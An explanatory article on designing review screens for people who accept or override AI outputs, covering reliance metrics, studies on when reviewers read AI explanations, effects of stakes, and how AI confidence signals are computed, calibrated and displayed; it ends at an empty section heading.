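# Showing AI reasoning and confidence to reviewers who must quickly accept or override

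## The review decision: accept or override an AI output

In human review of AI output, an AI system proposes an answer and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it takes effect. Content moderators work this way on flagged posts, radiologists on scans, accounts clerks on invoices, and programmers on the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run. Each post, scan, invoice or command is an item, and items usually arrive in a queue. Employers use the AI system largely to get through the queue faster, and they keep the reviewer because the system makes mistakes. How many of those mistakes the reviewer catches depends partly on skill and partly on what the screen shows in the few seconds available for each item.

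### One post on three screens

In an invented case, an amateur football club whose next opponent is Harbour Lane posts on its public page: "Last warning to Harbour Lane. On Saturday we burn you to the ground." The post breaks no rule, but when a moderator opens it, the AI system has classed it as a threat of violence and proposes removal.

The simplest screen shows the post, the line "Remove: threat of violence" and two buttons, accept and override. A fuller design adds "82% confident" and a short cue, the phrase "burn you to the ground". The fullest shows the system's whole reasoning, about 170 words covering the definition of a threat, the named target and the date. The fourth sentence of that reasoning notes that the account mostly posts match fixtures, and the conclusion after it is that the post should be removed.

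The decision point is the screen and the moment at which the moderator picks a button. An override is any rejection, change or reversal of the AI output. An informed override is based on something the reviewer has seen that shows the output is wrong, in this case the fixtures. A moderator who rejects the removal on a hunch also overrides the AI, and is right this time, but may let a real threat through ten items later by following the same hunch. An interaction step is anything the reviewer must do or wait for besides looking and deciding, such as clicking to open the reasoning, typing a justification or waiting five seconds for a button to become active. The three screens have no interaction steps and differ only in how much there is to read.

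A moderator who sees only the verdict has no grounds for disagreeing. The post looks like a threat and is labelled as one, and nothing on display links it to football. The short cue helps a little, since a moderator who follows sport may recognise the phrase as ordinary bluster, but it leaves out the fact that settles the matter. The full reasoning contains that fact, but to find it the moderator has to read to the fourth sentence on this item and on every other item in the queue, most of which the system got right. This reading adds to the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right.

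Both failures occur in practice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 works, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on meal planning for people with diabetes. Simple visual explanations encouraged passive acceptance, while written ones raised mental load and still did not stop people from following wrong advice. Physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* used software that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. Several said that carefully reviewing the drafts took up some of the time the tool saved. One assumed that the notes were accurate for visits in languages the physician did not speak, with no way to check them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies to patients' messages were longer than those clinicians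 wrote themselves and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, direct agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. In October 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that reading everything these agents produce would take even non-technical staff half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the assumptions and the breakdown. At 250 words a minute, reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week.

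These figures measure volumes of text, and nobody timed how long people took to read it. Much of the output probably doesn't need to be read, and few employers run agents on this scale. But the logs do show pressure on attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. Hochstein objects that the study didn't examine whether idle agents cost the business anything. This objection is fair for agents in general but weaker for a review queue, where every waiting item is a post still online or an invoice still unpaid.

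The choice of screen greatly affects reading time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment in which some participants saw only the AI verdict with a certainty figure and others also saw a written explanation. For one claim about windmills, the short version is 13 words long and the full explanation about 170. At the same reading speed as before, the short version takes roughly 3 seconds to read and the explanation 41. For a hypothetical queue of 1,000 such items, the totals are 52 minutes and more than 11 hours, excluding time spent looking at the evidence itself.

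Designers have long suspected that the answer lies between the two. Google PAIR's design guidance chapter, *Explainability + Trust*, recommends explaining only the aspects that affect the user's trust and decision. The chapter gives no measurements to support this advice and doesn't specify which aspects those are. In the football case, the decisive aspect was a detail the system had overlooked.

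### Four outcomes and how to count them

An AI output can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and overriding a right one is underreliance. The review is meant to produce the other two outcomes, in which the reviewer accepts a right output or overrides a wrong one.

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 items, the AI system gives each item one of two verdicts, such as keep or remove, and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer overrides 40 of the verdicts, 25 of which were wrong.

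| Invented queue of 1,000 items | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output right | 935 | 15 (underreliance) | 950 |
| AI output wrong | 25 (overreliance) | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 25 of 50, or 50%. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, also 50%. Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 15 of 950, or 1.6%. Final accuracy is 96%, because the reviewer accepted 935 right outputs and corrected 25 wrong ones, out of 1,000. With more than two possible answers, an override doesn't guarantee a correction, because the reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. Review time is the number of seconds from when the item appears to when the reviewer decides. A catch rate means little without it, since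 almost any reviewer could catch more errors with ten minutes per post.

If the reviewer had accepted everything without looking, final accuracy would have been 95%, so a whole shift of review added one percentage point. That gain is weak evidence of how well the reviewer worked. The next table, also invented, compares three reviewers who all finish at 96%.

| Invented reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Catch rate | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
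|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| Base example | 25 | 15 | 50% | 1.6% | 96% |
| Suspicious | 45 | 35 | 90% | 3.7% | 96% |

The cautious reviewer lets 40 errors through and the suspicious one lets through 5. Most platforms would want the suspicious reviewer if the errors are missed threats, but they might not if an override means deleting a lawful post. Accuracy counts accepting a wrong output and overriding a correct one as equally bad, so it cannot settle the choice. It is still the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed, while 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

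Counting overrides is no better, because the same number of overrides can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI system is right 66.7% of the time and people accept 66.7% of its outputs. Final accuracy can be 100% if every override falls on an error, or 33.3% if every override falls on a right answer. In the invented queue, 40 overrides could leave accuracy anywhere between 91% and 99%. A reviewer who chose the 40 items at random would, on average, catch 2 errors and spoil 38 right answers. The base example does better than this because the reviewer can tell bad outputs from good ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on the same distinction, separating how often people follow the AI system from how well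 they discriminate between its good and bad advice.

A few warning signs are still easy to compute. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists conditions under which reliance may be excessive, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong outputs than for right ones. The base example meets the first condition, since the reviewer accepts 96% of outputs and 95% are right. It does not meet the second, since the reviewer accepts 50% of wrong outputs and 98% of right ones. Only the second comparison reflects how well the reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones.

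The catch rate of 50% is, if anything, too high. Researchers often measure catch rates by planting errors, so that they know which outputs are wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught plain mistakes and omissions at about the same rate, which is a little surprising because an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. In legal drafting, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues, a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. Perhaps a physician who knows what a reply should contain can notice a gap without starting again, but that seems less likely for a missing precedent. Displayed reasoning won't give the reviewer grounds for an informed override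 if it has the same gap.

Rates measured in one setting also transfer poorly to another. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people used the AI verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, an apparent catch rate of 64%. But half of the verdicts were wrong by design, and the alternative to using one was "do more research", which is milder than an override. At the same rates, reviewers of the invented queue would send back 32 of the 50 wrong outputs and 252 of the 950 right ones. Somebody would have to research every returned item, and about one in nine would contain an error.

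It is also hard to infer reliance from a log of decisions, because a reviewer might have made the same decision without the AI. If the moderator would have mistaken the football post for a threat anyway, accepting the removal still counts as overreliance, even though the AI output changed nothing. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI output and let them revise their answer. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree, and measure how often people who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance) and how often people who were wrong switched to right advice (relative AI reliance). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree.

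Having reviewers answer before they see the AI output is the better test of influence, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. Working queues seldom do, because it adds a step. Instead, the reviewer sees the item and the AI output together, and the log records only the four outcomes. That may be enough for the employer, since a harmful post stays up regardless of what the reviewer would have decided alone. But the designer also needs to know why a reviewer wrongly accepted an output, because deference calls for a different screen than not knowing the rule.

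### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Questionnaires are popular because asking reviewers how far they trust the system is much easier than planting errors. But they measure trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is what people do with a given output. A reviewer may distrust a system and still accept its outputs because the queue is long. Another may rate it highly because it tends to agree with them. Some physicians in the scribe study admitted that their trust was probably higher than it should be.

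People's trust in an AI is loosely related to how often they use its verdict. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust ratings accounted for 18% of the variation in use. That figure needs some caution, because the paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement within each of its three explanation groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive correlation across all participants.

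Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show that how much people say they trust an AI can differ widely from how often they follow it. Students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. For one group, the assistant was wrong in all four opening conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each. They noticed the errors, and in the exit survey they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been right every time. Yet on the fifth question they still ended up with its answer 61% of the time. Each student had felt unsure about that question, and chance switching alone would have produced a rate of about 40%, so the assistant's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests. The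 ratings did put the groups in the right order, with 95% following the assistant that had always been right and 80% following the one that had been right half the time. Such ratings have some use for rough comparisons between systems, but nobody could have predicted the 61% rate from a rating of 2.5.

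## Why reviewers read or skip the AI's reasoning

A moderator who wrongly accepts the removal of the football post may have read the AI's reasoning and found it convincing, or may have only glanced at the verdict before pressing the button. The log records the same click in both cases, but improving the reasoning can help only if the moderator reads it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reading the AI's reasoning as a choice about effort. They borrow the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh, mostly without noticing, the time and mental effort a strategy takes against its benefits, such as a right answer or a bonus. Accepting the AI's output takes almost no effort, while checking it takes more but prevents some mistakes. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it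 makes checking noticeably easier.

Most earlier experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in several of them, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, which would explain the disappointing results. For example, checking a written argument about a reading-comprehension question still requires reading the passage, and checking a calorie estimate broken down by ingredient requires guessing the calories in each ingredient.

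### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on mazes because they could make a maze harder by enlarging it. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some screens also showed the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it that far could see the error. Across five studies, 731 people took part online.

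Study 1 (340 people) compared a bare verdict with a highlighted path, in mazes of three sizes. Study 2 added 170 people who got the same path as written directions beside the maze ("left, left, up"). In study 4, 114 new people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. In the table, a positive estimate means that people accepted more wrong outputs in the condition named first. Judging by their size, the estimates appear to be log-odds, and the last column converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. For example, an odds ratio of 5.7 corresponds to overreliance rates of 50% in one condition and 15% in the other.

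| Comparison | Maze | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze v. easy maze, verdict only | 25×25 v. 10×10 | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| Verdict only v. highlighted path | 10×10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | no clear difference |
| Verdict only v. highlighted path | 25×25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | no clear difference |
| Verdict only v. highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
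| Written directions v. highlighted path | 25×25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written directions v. highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| 1-cent bonus v. 50-cent bonus | 50×50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| Verdict only v. highlighted path, with bonuses | 50×50 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

The highlighted path made a large difference in the biggest mazes but no clear difference in the small ones, which nearly everyone could solve unaided. Written directions contained the same information, but an exploratory comparison found no difference between them and the verdict alone at any maze size. Payment also helped, though in study 4 the highlighted path had a larger effect than a fifty-fold increase in the bonus.

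Study 3 tested a display meant to make errors impossible to overlook. It added 31 people, and for 15 of them the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 accepted a wrong output. But the group was very small, and the display requires a system that can detect where its own path went wrong, which would probably not have proposed that path in the first place.

Study 5 measured how much 76 people would pay for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with the verdict alone for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. After each choice, the offer moved towards the amount at which the person found both options equally attractive. At that point, people gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.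 The preference was clear, but 19 credits were worth only about 2 cents in the medium maze.

### The case for bias

An older explanation attributes overreliance to bias. People may anchor on the first answer they see, or take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is sound. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information in them raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise states that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible, without closely examining their accuracy or logic. If so, a long explanation can do harm even when nobody reads it properly, whereas on the cost-benefit account an unread explanation has no effect.

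The maze results favour the cost-benefit account here, since people accepted the AI's verdict no more often when it came with written directions. But directions such as "left, left, up" can't persuade anyone the way a prose argument can. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people labelling text with the help of language models, participants who saw the models' explanations agreed more with the models' labels. The paper still uses the cost-benefit account to explain why explanations often fail, since reading and verifying text takes a lot of effort.

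*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a literature review, offers a way to reconcile these findings. It describes a large experiment on language-model answers in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Source citations and visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. The review separates cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative. A highlighted path that runs through a wall only helps the reviewer check the answer, while a fluent paragraph may mostly make the answer look authoritative. The effort required could then determine whether a reviewer reads the paragraph, and its persuasiveness could determine how it affects their decision.

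### A rule for when reading pays

A rough rule puts the cost-benefit account into numbers, although Vasconcelos and colleagues do not state it in this form. Reading is worthwhile if

p × g × L > t

where p is the chance that the AI output is wrong, g is the gain in catch rate from reading, L is the loss avoided by catching an error, expressed in seconds of work, and t is the extra seconds that reading takes.

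In an invented example, the AI is wrong on 5% of items, and each missed error adds 300 seconds of work later, perhaps in handling an appeal. Reading the full reasoning takes 14 extra seconds and raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points. This saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 300 = 6 seconds of later work per item, less than the reading time, so a reviewer with a sense of the odds skips it. A short cue takes 3 extra seconds to read and raises the catch rate by 30 points. It saves an average of 4.5 seconds, more than the reading time, so the same reviewer reads it.

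The next table applies the same invented figures to a queue of 1,000 items with 50 errors. The last column adds 300 seconds for each missed error.

| Invented queue of 1,000 items | Seconds per item | Review time | Errors caught | Review time plus cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6 | 1 h 40 min | 10 | 5 h 00 min |
| Verdict and short cue | 9 | 2 h 30 min | 25 | 4 h 35 min |
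| Full text, always read | 20 | 5 h 33 min | 30 | 7 h 13 min |
| Full text, read on 30% of items | 10.2 | 2 h 50 min | 16 | 5 h 40 min |

Reviewers catch the most errors with the full text if they read every word. If they read it on only 30% of items, they are slower and catch fewer errors than with the short cue. To catch 25 errors, as they do with the cue, they would have to read the text on 75% of items, which would take 16.5 seconds an item. A designer who tests the full-text screen on volunteers told to read everything will get the results in the third row of the table, but may well get those in the fourth row in practice.

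The ranking depends on how much harm an error does. With these figures, the full text beats the cue only if a missed error does harm equivalent to more than 2,200 seconds, or about 37 minutes, of work. Many medical errors do far more harm than that, but most misfiled invoices probably don't. The reviewer, who decides whether to read, also loses nothing from an error they never hear about, even though a wrongly removed post may lose their employer hours.

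### What people look at

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare formats for AI explanations and found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants studied a table of grades and background facts and answered both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. One group got no explanation, while the others were shown which facts had most influenced the suggestion, through highlights in the table, a bar chart or a text.

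The researchers hid an attention check in one of the explanations, an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who received it, 87% failed. People spent less than 5 seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of all cases. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, since final answers given within 2 seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people lingered over hard cases.

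Participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first one. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on.

The reading rule can account for this if p is the chance of an error given what the reviewer already thinks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer's first impression conflicts with the AI's output on one item in six. The AI is wrong on 20% of those items and 2% of the rest, which makes 5% overall. Reading the full text is then worth 24 seconds on the surprising items and 2.4 seconds on the others, so the reviewer reads it only when surprised. This is efficient, but about 17 of the 50 errors are in items that don't surprise the reviewer. The football post is one of them, because the moderator also thinks it looks like a threat.

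When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. With a text explanation, people took four times as long as with no explanation, and their odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high, although the interval around that figure runs from 2 to 22. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who saw text switched to right advice 77% of the time and to wrong advice 73%. Experienced participants did better, at 51% and 37%. These subgroup figures are descriptive, but they fit the bias account better than the cost-benefit one, because the newcomers spent the extra time and gained almost no ability to tell good advice from bad (g in the rule was close to zero).

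A written explanation can also lead reviewers to read less of the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two source documents for each claim. Those who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty opened both documents 83% of the time. With a written explanation, this fell to 55–57%. The cost-benefit account predicts this drop, because a summary leaves less to gain from reading the original. The three groups used the AI verdict about equally often, so the reduced reading did no measurable harm in this experiment. Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less. All participants had up to five minutes per claim, far more than a moderator gets.

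Gaze recordings show where reviewers looked, which reading times don't. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), a study of chest X-ray interpretation, argues for recording gaze because a final decision doesn't reveal whether the person went back to the original evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 16 hospital staff as they judged suggested changes to a shift plan. Each screen listed six suggestions, either with short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing" or without reasons. With reasons, the typical share of gaze on the advice panel rose from 19% to 24%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions in both versions. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the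 need to verify the plan by eye, but it is equally possible that staff simply verified less. The study didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

Physicians don't seem to turn to explanations when something looks wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated ward, physicians looked more at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the explanations. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but still let some unsafe ones through. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, an earlier study from 2024, found no correlation between how highly physicians rated the explanations and how often they looked at them. Reviewers' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether they use it.

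### What higher stakes change

Raising L should make people check more. It did in Study 4 of the maze series, but results from later experiments have been much less consistent.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked about 300 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Unaided people get about 55% of these reviews right, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words and a third saw a paragraph written by a language model. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. A separate condition with a 30-second limit made people rush and rely on the AI less appropriately.

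The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but it didn't reliably improve their decisions. When they saw no explanation, the penalty made them keep a right answer against wrong advice 6% less often. When they saw the written paragraph, they did so 8% less often. With highlighted words, this rate held steady, and they accepted right advice somewhat more often. The paragraph had improved reliance without the penalty, but the penalty cancelled that improvement. The language model had written each paragraph to justify whichever label the AI had given and could have justified the other label just as easily, so reading the paragraph for longer could do little to expose an error.

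Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that people accepted more wrong AI outputs when the stakes were higher, even though they took longer to decide. The 52 participants looked for signs of an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures and gave no reasons. One group could lose a £1.50 bonus and learned that the disease was mild, while the other could lose £4.50 and learned that it was life-threatening. With low stakes, people who deliberated longer were more likely to keep a right answer despite wrong advice. In the study's estimates, that link disappeared with high stakes. The sample was small, and both groups gave the task the same typical importance rating, the maximum of 5, so the difference in stakes may have felt smaller to participants than Johnson intended.

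These results contradict the maze study less than they seem to. Extra effort in a maze reveals a visible wall, but in the hotel reviews and the block creatures it revealed nothing that settled whether the AI was right. When g is near zero, raising L still leaves their product near zero, and a worried reviewer with no way to check may find it safer to go along with the AI.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people almost no way to check the AI's advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI advice was nearly always wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, a reward of 10 cents for right answers and an equal fine for wrong ones cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six.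 Accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% achieved by people who faced the same payments without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, as it does in a review queue, and payments reduced its effect only a little. Without payments, people shown the advice declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. With payments, they declined 7% of the time, compared with 39%.

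### Where the account fails

The rule assumes that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. Usually they have to guess, and a long run of correct outputs from a good system can make them guess too low. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the chance of 30 correct ones in a row is still about 21%. A reviewer who concludes from such a run that the error rate is 1% will value the short cue from the invented example at 0.9 seconds and skip that too. Ten of the participants in the hotel-review experiment said they began relying on the AI once it had agreed with their first few judgments, although both they and the AI were close to guessing, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

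In most of these experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than it would be in a queue that an employer considers fit for automation. It was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 27% of the student cases, 30% of the block creatures and half of the hotel reviews and fact-checked claims. If the rule is even roughly right, people read more under those conditions than they would at a 5% error rate, so the reported reading rates are probably higher than they would be in such a queue.

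Habit is harder to fit into the rule. A reviewer who has accepted 200 items does not decide afresh whether the next one is worth checking, and the routine may deepen over a long session. One of Shaw and Nave's experiments, published in January 2026, gave some participants a reason to check the AI's answers and the information needed to judge its error rate. Half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and an instant message after each response saying whether it was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The bonus and feedback changed performance overall, but faulty AI answers still lowered accuracy. People who were only weighing effort against benefit should have responded more strongly, unless the puzzles were too hard to check.

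The other weak point is the maze task itself, because a maze has one right exit and the AI's path either crosses a wall or doesn't. In content moderation, it can be unclear whether a post is a threat. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because the effects looked small. Their explanation is that people could skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one. This is plausible, and at least 17 of 57 participants in one condition mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. But reading passages is closer to moderating posts than solving mazes is, and the predicted effect did not show up in the passage studies.

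Professionals may also refuse to read explanations at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for proof that the tool had passed clinical validation. In effect, they wanted to learn the tool's error rate once rather than spend time on an explanation for every patient. Clinicians can use an average error rate to decide how far to trust the tool in general, but not to identify the patients for whom it is wrong.

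## Showing confidence as a number, word or colour

A confidence signal estimates how likely each AI output is to be right, so that the reviewer can tell doubtful items from safe ones. An average error rate can't do this because it is the same for every item in a queue. The "82% confident" beside the football post is a confidence signal. It adds almost no reading and no interaction step, but it helps the moderator only if outputs marked 82% are wrong more often than outputs marked 98%.

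### Where the value comes from

Developers can calculate a language model's confidence in an answer from the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual formula, the geometric mean of these probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, that is the cube root of their product, 0.88. Taking a mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. But models that reason at length before answering produce many unimportant tokens, which distort the mean. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that developers may count only the tokens of the final answer for these models.

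Developers can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, but the answers tend to be too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of the model's explanation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts alone don't reliably fix this.

The remaining common method is to run the model several times on the same item and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six of ten runs give the most common answer, so the confidence is 0.6. The paper cites evidence that agreement is often better calibrated than a percentage stated by the model. The extra runs take computing time but needn't delay the reviewer, because the system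 can finish them while the item waits in the queue. Agreement doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes on every run.

All of these methods can fail on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 difficult science questions using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence. It was 0.19 for a third method, which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true". Fifty questions are too few to rank the three methods reliably, but none of the correlations is high. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got nearly all of the answers wrong. It gave a usable confidence percentage for only three problems, and those percentages averaged 92%.

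### What calibration means and how to measure it

A signal is calibrated if the stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80% are right. The standard measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the outputs by confidence, divide them into groups, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

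expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 items, the system gives 900 outputs a confidence of 99% and the other 100 a confidence of 80%. It is right on 98% of the first group and 68% of the second. The gaps are 1 and 12 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 points. The stated confidence is far too high on the doubtful items, where the reviewer most needs it, yet the overall error looks excellent.

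Calibration also doesn't measure whether a confidence signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. A system that is right on 95% of a queue could mark every item 95% and be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer would not know which items to check. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Marking every item 95% scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random, and the two groups in the invented queue score 0.78.

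Developers can improve both qualities by training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training replaced a model's confident errors with uncertain ones. But calibration is still worse on unfamiliar material after training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training combined with repeated answers cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on the kinds of question used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. *Position* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at tasks, can make calibration worse. A vendor's calibration figure is therefore a poor guide to calibration on a queue of posts or invoices unless it was measured on that queue.

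### One value in several forms

The same confidence value can be shown in different forms. The reading times in this table assume 250 words a minute and leave out the time spent thinking about what the signal means.

| Form | Invented example for the football post | Words | Reading time for an invented queue of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 82% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Frequency | Right 8 times out of 10 on similar posts | 9 | 36 minutes |
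| Word | Probably right | 2 | 8 minutes |
| Coloured band | Amber stripe | 0 | almost none |
| Short list | Threat of violence or sports banter | 6 | 24 minutes |

Google PAIR considers percentages risky because they assume users understand probability, and a newcomer may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. Small differences also don't help if the reviewer would do the same thing at 85.8% as at 87%. Bands such as high, medium and low avoid false precision, but the designer has to choose the cut-off points. The guidance recommends telling users what to do in each band. For example, it is more useful for an amber stripe to mean "check this one" than "between 70% and 90%".

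People also disagree about what the figure refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users described what an AI's confidence meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reviewer who takes 98% to mean "already verified" will check less than one who takes it to mean "wrong on one item in fifty". The frequency in the table takes about two seconds longer to read than the bare percentage, but it makes the intended meaning clear. An employer could instead explain the percentage once in training, which would save most of that time.

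The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, sources, sources plus a confident or cautious sentence, or nothing extra. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so marked confidence affected ratings about as much as actual accuracy did, and both effects were small. Labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages. Participants had to look for at least 30 seconds and had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show which format is fastest or leads to better overrides.

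### From the 2020 result to recent experiments

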